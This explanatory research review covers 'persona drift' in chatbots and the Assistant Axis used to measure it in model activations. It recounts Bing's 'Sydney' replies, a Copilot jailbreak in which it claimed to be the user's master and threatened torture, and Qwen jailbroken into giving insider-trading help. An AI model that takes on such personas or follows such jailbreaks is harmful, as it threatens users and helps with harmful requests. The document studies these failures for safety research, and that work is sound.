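# Drift from the Default Assistant Persona as a Predictor of Unsafe Outputs

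## The assistant persona and how a model can leave it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The model can write as almost any character, but its developers train it to speak by default as a helpful assistant, which researchers call the assistant persona. Persona drift is when a model moves away from that persona during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) reported that this drift could be tracked inside three models with a single number, and that harmful answers were more frequent when the models had drifted away from the assistant.

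People saw this behavior well before anyone measured it. In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chat version of its Bing search engine, which ran on an OpenAI model, with a small group of users. One of them, the technology columnist Kevin Roose, described his two-hour conversation with the chatbot in a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. At first the chatbot called itself Bing and politely declined to reveal its internal code name. Roose then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide, and asked what the chatbot's shadow self would want. Its replies turned to hacking computers and spreading misinformation. After about an hour, it wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him, and it kept returning to this when he changed the subject. When he asked for help buying a lawn rake, it gave sensible advice and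 a list of links, then resumed its declarations of love.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a company blog post from the same month, attributed such replies to chats of 15 or more questions. Microsoft wrote that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the user's tone. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, recall that the company then temporarily limited conversation length. Roose admitted that he had pushed the system on purpose. His transcript records only behavior, so without looking inside the model, we cannot tell whether it had left a default character or was just answering dark questions in kind.

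### From base model to assistant

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which has no default character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives an example. Given the text "What's the capital of France?", a base model might continue with "What's the capital of Germany?" instead of answering, because lists of such questions are common in the training text.

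To predict text well, a model needs some grasp of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that a base model helped to write. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. The same holds for a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. In this literature, a persona is any character that a model can speak as, such as David, a teacher, a ghost or a criminal hacker.

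The assistant started out as another of these characters. Researchers found that if they wrote the prompt as a script, with a user's line followed by a blank line for an assistant, a base model would fill in the blank with an answer. Post-training, the second stage, teaches the model to play the assistant by default. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a base model on chats that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank different answers and used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated kinds of output more likely, to bring the model closer to their preferences.

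Early versions of the assistant character had little detail. ChatGPT's first system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) opened with the statement that "Assistant" was a large language model trained by OpenAI, which gave almost no information about the character. OpenAI and its rivals have since written much fuller descriptions. But post-training does not delete the other characters a model can play, and a chat model can still write a villain's monologue when asked.

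A single message can sometimes bring out another persona. In February 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot, shared a prompt that complained about the chatbot's supposed new name, SupremacyAGI, and a supposed legal duty to worship it. Understanding AI quotes typical replies, in which Copilot took the name, claimed to be the user's master and threatened torture. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days. It also blamed deliberate trickery for other disturbing Copilot replies that month, but Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had received mixed messages about suicide, told Davalos and Bass that he had done nothing sneaky. A company can reasonably hold attackers responsible for the replies they provoke, but a model that changes character in an ordinary conversation endangers people who did nothing to cause the change.

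According to what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, a model learns many characters in pre-training, post-training selects and refines one of them, and users of an AI assistant mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how complete it is. In particular, they leave open whether a model could have goals that belong to no character. If it could, keeping the model in character would not be enough to make it safe.

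### Measuring a character inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80. When Qwen processes the word "bank", it computes 64 lists in turn, and these lists differ between a text about rivers and a text about money.

Each list is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can represent a property of the text. Researchers usually find such a direction by averaging the activations from text that has the property and subtracting the average from text that lacks it, or the reverse. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who contrasted prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" to obtain a direction that controls the sentiment of a model's writing. The Assistant Axis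 comes from the same kind of subtraction, applied to the default assistant and a large cast of other characters.

A projection is a single number for how far an activation lies along a direction. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a direction of length one, the projection is their dot product:

⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

If activations had two dimensions instead of thousands and *v* were (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) would have a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The activation (4, −3) is just as long, but its projection would be 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, because it lies at a right angle to *v*. To follow a conversation, Lu and colleagues average the projection over all the tokens in each reply, which gives one number per turn. A higher number on their axis means the activations are more assistant-like.

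Steering is the standard test of whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behavior or only correlates with it. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and checks whether the text changes. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the prompt told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, Qwen answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. When steered away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo.

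These experiments produce far more answers than people can read, so researchers use a second language model, called the judge model, to label them. Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to mark answers as harmful or harmless, and its labels agreed with a human evaluator's on 91.6% of 200 samples. Because the two disagreed on about one label in twelve, a judge like this can detect a large difference between two conditions, but a gap of two or three percentage points is much less reliable.

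The method does not guarantee that a model has exactly one assistant direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast between assistant and role-play activations and uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming it is the unique or correct one. This caution seems right, because a different set of contrasting characters or a different layer would give a somewhat different *v*.

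### Two meanings of persona drift

The older meaning of the term concerns a character that somebody assigns to the model. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li and colleagues had two language models talk to each other, each under its own system prompt, and tested how well the models kept to their instructions. They found significant drift within eight rounds and suspected that attention decay was the cause. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and the system prompt's share of that weight shrinks as the conversation grows. Their remedy, split-softmax, raises that share while the model is running, without retraining.

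*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still defines the term this way, as divergence from an assigned role. It cites work by Yan and colleagues in which models stop following the constraints a user has set and return to their default way of responding. A model that drifts in this sense therefore tends to end up in the default assistant persona.

Lu and colleagues use the term for nearly the reverse, when a model leaves the default persona that post-training gave it. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, uses the term the same way. The explanation for one kind of drift doesn't carry over well to the other, despite the shared name. The model had no system prompt in the test conversations Lu and colleagues used to measure drift, so it had no assigned instructions to lose. From here on, persona drift means departure from the trained default.

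### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that researchers can measure, inside a model, how far it has moved from its default assistant persona, and that a greater distance signals a higher risk of unsafe output. The first part could be true even if the second is false.

The projection might measure the style of the text instead of the model's distance from the assistant persona. A conversation about grief differs from one about spreadsheets in vocabulary and tone, whichever persona is speaking. The projection would be measuring style if it fell whenever the text became emotional or poetic, even while the model still described itself as an AI and gave sober advice. It would also count against the measurement if steering along the direction didn't change how the model describes itself, though the São Paulo economist is a small piece of evidence that it does, or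 if researchers couldn't find a comparable direction in other models.

A subtler failure is a change of character that the direction misses. Lu and colleagues call it "likely flawed" to assume that the assistant corresponds to a straight line in activation space, and they suspect that part of the persona is encoded in the model's weights and doesn't appear as such in its activations. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, notes that drift along the axis is movement away from the default and does not identify the persona that replaces it. The study also tried to change how many dollars a model sent to its counterpart by intervening on the axis and on directions for particular roles and traits. The largest change was $0.42, from the Assistant Axis, compared with a gap of $1.66 that arose without any intervention. At least one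 sizable change in social behavior therefore seems to lie mostly off the axis.

The second part of the claim is that harmful answers are more common far from the default assistant than near it. Equal rates in both places would count against it, as would a large share of harm near the default. A model that plays a kindly ghost is far from the assistant and harms nobody, but one harmless character doesn't contradict a claim about rates. Lu and colleagues separate the construction of a persona from its stabilization. A badly constructed assistant, such as one that agrees with everything, could encourage a user's delusion without drifting from its default persona, so measuring drift would give no warning of the harm.

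The conversation itself could also cause both the low projection and the unsafe output. A distressed user might lower the projection and, for unrelated reasons, make a bad answer more likely. In that case the projection could still serve as a warning, though perhaps no better than the user's messages would. But holding the model near its default while the user's messages stayed the same would not reduce the harm.

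Drift can cause harm and still be a poor warning sign if harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a thousand goes badly, and that a threshold on the projection catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. A developer therefore can't decide whether to interrupt a conversation just by knowing that drift and harm are correlated. The decision depends on the rate of false alarms among ordinary users, many of whom talk to chatbots about their feelings or about AI and come to no harm.

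The meaning of "unsafe" also matters. Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs several of the paper's authors, opens its plain-language summary by listing evil alter egos, amplified delusions, and blackmail in hypothetical scenarios. The paper's statistics on harm cover only whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the evidence on delusions, isolation and suicide comes from individual conversations.

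All of these tests need access to activations, which outsiders do not have for commercial chatbots. Lu and colleagues used three models whose weights anyone can download (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Language models played most of the users. As they note, none was a frontier model, and none used reasoning training (they switched off Qwen's thinking mode). Bing and Copilot made the problem famous, but only Microsoft and OpenAI could have checked whether their odd replies came with a drop along any such direction.

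## How the assistant direction is found in a model's activations

Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions repeatedly, sometimes in character and sometimes not. They then compared the activations to locate the default assistant among the other characters a model can play. Several choices in this procedure affect how the resulting number can be interpreted.

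### Collecting the role vectors

Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The roles include ordinary people, such as a gamer and an editor, as well as an oracle, a hive and an egregore (an occult term for a group mind). Claude then wrote five system prompts for each role, each telling the model in different words to be that character. The researchers also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 per model.

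Each model also answered the 240 questions as itself, once with no system prompt and once with each of four bland ones, such as "Respond as yourself". That gave another 1,200 answers per model.

Every character answers the same questions, so the topic contributes about equally to both averages and mostly cancels in the subtraction. If a pirate talked only about ships and an accountant only about tax, the difference between their activations would partly reflect the topics rather than the speakers. Differences in style remain, because a bard and a consultant choose different words to answer the same question.

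Models don't always play the role they are assigned, so GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, graded each answer from 0 to 3. A refusal scored 0, and an offer to help without playing the role scored 1. An answer scored 2 if the model still identified itself as an AI but showed some of the role's qualities, and 3 if it was fully in character. Lu and colleagues discarded the 0s and 1s and grouped the 2s and 3s separately, so the robot role could produce two vectors, "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They dropped any group with fewer than ten answers.

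For each remaining group, the researchers averaged the activations across all tokens of the answers into a single list of numbers, called a role vector. They read these activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to, and used the middle layer for most of the analysis. This gave 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Some may average barely ten answers and others hundreds, so they aren't equally reliable.

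### The main ways in which characters differ

Each role vector has thousands of entries, so a few hundred of them can't be plotted directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarize such data. For example, if the heights and arm lengths of a thousand people were plotted with one point per person, the points would form a long, thin cloud, because tall people tend to have long arms. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, which here would be something like overall body size. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at a right angle to the earlier ones, until no spread is left.

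For role vectors *r*₁ to *r*ₙ with average *r̄*, the first component is the direction *u* of length one that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/n) Σ ⟨*r*ᵢ − *r̄*, *u*⟩²

The quantity is the variance of the roles along *u*. The formula does not refer to the assistant, and Lu and colleagues left the default answers out of the calculation, so any relation between the first component and the assistant would be a finding about the model.

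PCA doesn't name its components, so the researchers interpreted them by looking at where each role fell. Llama's first component has the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard at one end and the interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. Qwen's runs from the bohemian, wanderer and trickster to the evaluator, examiner and reviewer.

The hundreds of roles differ in relatively few ways. In Gemma, 4 components account for 70% of the variance among role vectors, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues therefore describe persona space as low-dimensional, a term that fits Gemma better than Llama. The low dimensionality is also partly a result of averaging, because taking the mean of many answers removes most of the variation between them.

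Components can't be compared directly between models, because the 500th number in Gemma's activations doesn't correspond to the 500th number in Llama's. Lu and colleagues instead compared how each role scored on the components. A role's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the component, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at a right angle. Scores on the first component correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, which both have swarms and hives at one end and teenagers and procrastinators at the other, but Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs.

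Characters fall in much the same order along the main component in models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, so the order is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. But it could still reflect writing style rather than similarity to the assistant, since models trained on similar web text might all separate poetic speech from business prose.

The position of the default answers is better evidence that the first component measures how assistant-like a response is. Lu and colleagues projected the average default activation onto each of the top ten components and expressed its position on a scale from 0 (the role with the lowest projection) to 1 (the role with the highest). If the roles ran from −10 to 10, for example, a default at 9.4 would have a position of 0.97 and lie 0.03 from the nearer end. They report a distance of 0.03 on the first component but don't tie the figure to a particular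 model. On the other nine components, the distance was between 0.27 and 0.50, where 0.50 is the exact middle. The default is therefore near an extreme only on the first component, and the consultant and reviewer roles are near the same end.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with 240 character traits in place of roles. Conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end of the first trait component, and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. These are roughly the traits a developer would encourage and discourage in an assistant. The similarity between any two models was above 0.81.

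The design of the dataset weakens the claim that being assistant-like is the main way characters differ. Qwen has 463 role vectors from at most 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed both a "fully" and a "somewhat" version. In the "somewhat" answers, the model still identifies itself as an AI. Some of the spread along the first component may just reflect whether the answers mention being an AI.

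The result did not hold in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 that Lu and colleagues analyzed for their experiments with base models. The model's first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default answers did not fall at one end of it.

Lu and colleagues called the Assistant Axis the "leading component" of persona space in their January 2026 abstract. In the abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, they wrote only that they find such an axis in the activation space of several models. They also removed a sentence on the mystical style that strong steering can bring out and another on pre-trained models. They kept the claims about drift, harmful behavior and stabilization, and the conclusion that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona. These cuts aren't retractions, but the weaker wording on the leading component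 fits the Llama 3.1 result better.

### The axis as a subtraction

Because the first component might mean something else in another model, Lu and colleagues do not use it as their main measure. They define the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average of all the "fully role-playing" vectors, and they compute it separately at every layer:

*v* = *d̄* − (1/m) Σ *r*ᵢ

Here *d̄* is the average over the default answers, and the sum runs over the *m* roles that the model played fully. Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction of length one.

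To illustrate the steps, suppose each activation has only two numbers, the model has only two role vectors, (1, 3) and (3, −1), and its average default activation is (6, 1).

- The average of the roles is ((1 + 3)/2, (3 − 1)/2) = (2, 1).
- The default minus that average is (6, 1) − (2, 1) = (4, 0).
- This difference has length 4, so the axis is (4, 0)/4 = (1, 0).
- A new response with the activation (3, 2) has a projection of 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3.

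We interpret the 3 by comparing it with the projections of the default, which is 6, and the average role, which is 2. The new response is a quarter of the way from the average role to the default. Its second number, also 2, doesn't affect the result.

The same example shows that the axis and the first principal component can point in different directions. The two roles differ from their average by (−1, 2) and (1, −2), so the first component runs along (1, −2). Scaled to length one, that is about (0.45, −0.89), and its cosine similarity with the axis (1, 0) is only 0.45. The two directions need not agree because PCA measures how the roles differ from one another, while the axis is the difference between the default and the roles' average.

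In the three real models, the axis and the first component agree fairly well. Their cosine similarity was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer, which is high because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would normally have a cosine close to zero. But at a cosine of 0.71, the angle between them is about 45 degrees, and about half of the axis's squared length lies outside the first component. The two are therefore not interchangeable, which may be why the component did worse in some of the later experiments.

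The axis also needs checking against ordinary conversation, where people seldom ask a chatbot to play a role such as a leviathan. Lu and colleagues took 18,777 assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large chat dataset, and measured how much of the variance in their activations falls within persona space. The share was between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model. They attribute the rest to factors such as the content and syntax of the reply. These percentages are totals for hundreds of components, so the first component's share must be smaller. Two replies with the same projection can therefore differ in most respects, although a warning signal doesn't have to capture everything about a reply. The percentages also don't show whether the persona part reflects a character or a tone of voice.

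In Qwen, the traits closest to the assistant direction include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those furthest from it include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. The role of generalist is close to the default assistant in all three models, but the defaults differ somewhat in character. Gemma's is most similar to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic. Each model needs its own axis, and projections cannot be compared between models. A demo from Anthropic and Neuronpedia displays the projection while users chat with a model.

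### How much of the axis predates post-training

Most of a chat model's knowledge comes from its base model, so the assistant direction might already exist before the model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the simpler test, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the chat version had written and recorded the base model's activations. They then built role vectors and ran PCA as before. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default answers again fell at one end of the first component. The researchers conclude that these differences between characters are probably learned in pre-training.

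That seems right, but the experiment can't rule out that the projection partly measures writing style. The base model produced nearly the same components while reading text that another model had written, without playing a character itself. The components must therefore reflect something a model can pick up from the text, which could be the kind of person speaking or only the style of the prose.

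The other test involved steering. Since a base model continues text instead of answering questions, Lu and colleagues gave it unfinished first-person sentences, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The model had to invent a speaker to finish them.

Researchers took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added multiples of it to the activations of the matching base models, and generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the completions into categories. With stronger steering toward the assistant, more of the speakers in the completions had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and markedly fewer described a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also became more agreeable (friendly, kind, helpful). Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious,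 while Llama's became less creative and curious.

Lu and colleagues think this suggests that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that it picked up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The first claim has direct support, because steering with a meaningless direction would be unlikely to change the speakers from priests to consultants in two separate models. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Claude's ten categories for a speaker's purpose included none for AI systems, so any completion with a chatbot as the speaker would probably have been classed as "other". The researchers chose the categories after looking at summaries of the completions, which suggests that such speakers were rare, but they give no count.

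Neither experiment measures how much of the axis existed before chat training. The steering test shows that the direction already has a meaningful effect in a base model. But because the direction came from the chat models, the test doesn't show that it would stand out in the base model's own activations.

### Smaller features within the direction

A single direction can combine several properties that usually occur together. Unlike a step along (1, 0) in the toy example, which changes only the first coordinate, a step along the axis in a real model could make the model more formal, more helpful and less theatrical all at once. *Many Are My Names* comes closest to separating such properties, though it uses its contrast between assistant and role-play activations only as a measuring scale.

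Its researchers, at the University of Luxembourg, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and then rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here the *d*s are the dictionary's directions and the *a*s are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one activation. A feature is a dictionary direction together with its strength. Features tend to be easier to interpret than individual numbers in the activations, though each one may not stand for a single idea.

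The Luxembourg team studied Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model than the three above, at layers 9, 17 and 22 of its 34. They collected 42,500 short outputs in three settings, in which the model answered as the default assistant, played a character (a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy), or wrote a story. All of the prompts involved emotions, because the team assumed that emotional exchanges would bring out differences between speakers. They filtered out features that were rarely active, didn't distinguish the settings, or had weak or inconsistent effects, which left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers. They then steered each one up and down, and a judge model described what changed.

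Only 15 of these features brought out the assistant persona, and their effects varied by layer. At layer 9, some made the model step out of a role and comment on how it would play the part. Most of those at layer 17 produced the assistant's manners, such as comforting the user or asking whether there were any questions. Layer 22 had two narrow features, one for having a task to process and one for being a language model made by Google.

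The role-play characters shared more of the assistant's features than expected. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of outputs for the assistant and for each of the four characters, including the dog. For characters in stories, features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of outputs, with one exception at layer 9. Gemma seems to remain an assistant when it plays a janitor on request, but not when the janitor is a character in a story.

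Role-play and stories were both set apart from the assistant by a state that the team named Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character instead of about it. They tied this state mainly to two features at layer 9. One was active in 4.3% of the assistant's outputs, 45% of the English teacher's and at least 97.5% of the other three characters'. Turning both features down made Gemma write like an assistant attempting a story.

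The mode sometimes appeared without any role prompt, most often when the user expressed stress (23% of outputs) or anger (16.2%). The assistant's replies could then become theatrical, with stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. The team regards the mode as a feature-level counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis.

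If the same holds in larger models, we should read the axis differently. Subtracting one average from another removes whatever they have in common. In the toy example, the default (6, 1) and the average role (2, 1) had the same second number, so their difference there was 0. Similarly, if a model keeps validating feelings and offering help while it plays a character, those habits will largely cancel out of *v*, even though most people would count them as part of being an assistant. *v* would then mostly reflect the difference between writing from inside a character and standing outside one. A low projection might mean that the model has become immersed in a character, and a high one that it hasn't, and the projection might reveal little about how good an assistant the model is being.

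This is an inference, because the Luxembourg team did not decompose the axis that Lu and colleagues built. They built their own contrast from four characters instead of 275 roles, in a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 27 to 70 billion. They replicated the main pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, another small model.

### Whether one line can represent the assistant

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, whatever the shape of the data. The method would have produced an "Assistant Axis" even if the assistant were a curved region in activation space, or several separate clusters. The checks above show that the axis captures real information about the assistant, but not that it captures all of it, and Lu and colleagues doubt that it does.

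In the toy example, the default is at (6, 1) and the average role is 4 units away at (2, 1). A response at (6, 9) is 8 units from the default, twice as far as the average role, but it also projects to 6 because the projection doesn't measure movement at a right angle to the axis. A response at (9, 1) projects to 9, which would make it more assistant-like than the default. But if the persona is a region with limits on every side, going that far past the default would also mean leaving the persona.

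The assistant end of the line corresponds to one character, but the other end is an average of ghosts, bards, hackers and teenagers, and need not match any actual character. When the researchers pushed the models toward that end, Qwen tended to invent a human biography and Gemma tended to use nonhuman names.

The projection would also miss any part of the persona that exists only in the weights. For example, a readiness to refuse certain requests might not show up in the activations until somebody makes such a request. Lu and colleagues expect that their 275 roles don't cover some dimensions of character, and that prompting a model to play a role doesn't always elicit the role properly. They suggest eliciting characters through longer conversations, or by writing the first words of the model's answer.

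The projection is a crude measure, but it can still give useful warnings. A low projection is better evidence of a change than a high projection is of no change. One way to find out how much the projection misses would be to compare it, on the same conversations, with a more flexible measure, such as the distance from the whole distribution of default answers.

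## Which conversations move a model away from the assistant

Kevin Roose's chat with Bing was long, personal and deliberately provocative, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Lu and colleagues compared four common kinds of conversation under the same conditions, without jailbreaks: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about the user's emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI.

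### Four kinds of conversation

For each domain, the researchers wrote five user profiles, each with a short backstory and a typical way of using chatbots. Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, proposed 20 topics for each profile, which gave 100 conversations per domain. A language model playing the user received the domain, profile and topic, then chatted with the model under test for up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 played the user in separate runs, in case one model's way of playing the user skewed the results. A person checked that the transcripts read naturally.

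The researchers averaged the activations at each turn across conversations and projected the averages onto the Assistant Axis. The projection fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's usual range. It ended much lower in therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with all three simulated users.

Every combination of model and simulated user gave the same pattern, so the difference between the domains is unlikely to be due to chance. The coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit as the others and stayed in range, which suggests that length alone doesn't move a model, at least within 15 turns. Microsoft had attributed Bing's odd replies both to long sessions and to the model taking on the user's tone. These results fit the second explanation better, though coding sessions much longer than 15 turns may be different.

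The average at each turn includes only the conversations that lasted that long, and the researchers dropped any turn that fewer than ten reached. If the calmer conversations ended sooner, the later averages would fall even if no single conversation had drifted. This effect is probably small, because the conversations seem to have averaged 12 or 13 turns. A bigger limitation is that the averages don't show whether 100 therapy conversations all drifted somewhat or 30 of them drifted a long way. A developer would need to know this to choose a threshold for warnings.

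### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves a model within a conversation, Lu and colleagues analyzed the individual user messages, 15,000 for each model under test. A small Alibaba model turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers in which messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then used ridge regression to predict the projection of each answer from the message just before it. If *e*ₜ is the embedding of the message at turn *t* and *p*ₜ is the projection of the answer, the prediction has the form

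*p*ₜ ≈ ⟨*w*, *e*ₜ⟩ + *b*

The regression finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the errors small, with a penalty on large weights so that the fit depends less on peculiarities of a few messages. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variance in the outcome that the prediction accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average.

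R² was between 0.53 and 0.77, depending on the model. But when the researchers used the same embeddings to predict the change from the previous answer, *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁, R² was only 0.10. They conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

These figures are consistent with each other, and the 0.10 is compatible with each message having a strong effect. Suppose a personal confession always puts the next answer at 2 and a coding question always puts it at 6, whatever came earlier. The latest message then predicts the position perfectly. But it predicts the change poorly, because a confession lowers the projection by 4 if it follows a coding question and by 0 if it follows another confession. In a real conversation, most messages resemble the previous one, so most changes are small and hard to predict.

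The higher figures also need some caution. The messages came from all four domains, which have different average projections, and an embedding easily distinguishes a message about code from one about grief. The regression could therefore score well mainly by identifying the domain. It might do worse at predicting which therapy messages lower the projection most, which would also matter to a developer.

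If the latest message largely determines the next answer's projection, the word "drift" is slightly misleading, because it suggests gradual movement in which each position builds on the last. The regression fits better with a model that responds mostly to the latest message and depends little on its own earlier position. However, Lu and colleagues point out that each message depends on the conversation so far. A user who gets a warm reply to a small confession may make a bigger one, which may lower the projection further. The conversation can therefore drift even if the model is responding only to the latest message.

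I would therefore keep the word "drift" for the path a conversation takes, without assuming that a shift in one turn carries over to the next. To check whether it does, one could insert the same message at turn 2 and turn 14 and compare the answers' projections. A large difference would mean that the earlier turns affect the answer beyond the effect of the message itself.

The regression also makes it less certain that the projection is a better warning sign than the user's messages, because it estimated the projection from those messages alone. It used an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a developer could do the same.

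### Messages that move a model and messages that hold it

The researchers next grouped the messages by meaning with k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the group whose average is nearest. They then described the groups that led to the lowest and highest projections. The examples below are paraphrased from Lu and colleagues.

| Effect on the next answer | Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|---|
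| Low projection | Pushing the model to reflect on itself | You're still hedging and acting as if your training constrains you |
| Low projection | Demanding an account of its experience | Describe the taste of the air once the tokens have run out |
| Low projection | Asking for a particular authorial voice | Make this rougher and more ironic, with a hint of spiritualism |
| Low projection | Revealing emotional vulnerability | My hands shook badly at a pottery class last month |
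| High projection | Setting a bounded task | Write a checklist for catching extra rows during quality checks |
| High projection | Asking a technical question | Does zeroing the negative eigenvalues bias the reconstruction? |
| High projection | Editing and refining | The third option is closest, but it has too many buzzwords |
| High projection | Asking for practical instructions | How do you usually set coverage thresholds for automated tests? |

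The pottery student's message is the most worrying entry in the table because people say such things to friends, doctors and chatbots without wanting any of them to change character. Someone who demands to know what being a model feels like, by contrast, is inviting it to speak as something other than an assistant.

A model's projection also falls when it writes in an authorial voice that a user requested, such as a rough, ironic one, so a low projection can be a sign that the model is following instructions. The writing conversations may have drifted only slightly because they could contain both requests for a voice, which lower the projection, and requests for edits, which keep it high.

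The table doesn't rule out that the projection measures only style. The high-projection messages mostly call for plain, factual prose, and the low-projection messages mostly call for personal or literary prose.

### How ordinary questions brought Qwen back

Lu and colleagues also examined individual conversations and found three common sources of drift: a single jailbreak prompt, a user slowly escalating over a long conversation, and content that causes drift without anyone intending it. One of their jailbreak examples is interesting mainly for how the model recovered.

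The user's opening message told Qwen to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Qwen complied, and its projection dropped as it began supplying unethical information. The projection also fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story. It rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research before expanding a portfolio. After enough explanations, the projection returned to the assistant range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

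Qwen recovered without being told to stop playing the broker. This fits the regression well, because if earlier drift has little effect on a model's next response, the model should return when the user asks ordinary questions. The refusals are harder to interpret, because the earlier questions weren't about passports and Qwen might have refused the passport question more often at any point. Asking it near the start as well would have made the comparison fairer. Qwen also still answered half the time after the recovery, so a projection in the normal range didn't mean that the jailbreak had completely stopped working.

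The researchers describe the recovery as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", a state that the model settles into from many starting points. But the user's how-to questions were pushing Qwen toward the assistant the whole time. An attractor would bring the model back even without those questions, for example during a run of neutral messages.

### Attractor states when models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in conversations with no human participant. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were different models. Several were commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They measured the text of the debates, not the models' activations,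 so their results don't show where the models were on the Assistant Axis.

The researchers turned each answer into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Debates between copies of the same model started in a shared region of this space, then moved toward an area characteristic of that model. This also happened without assigned sides, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds.

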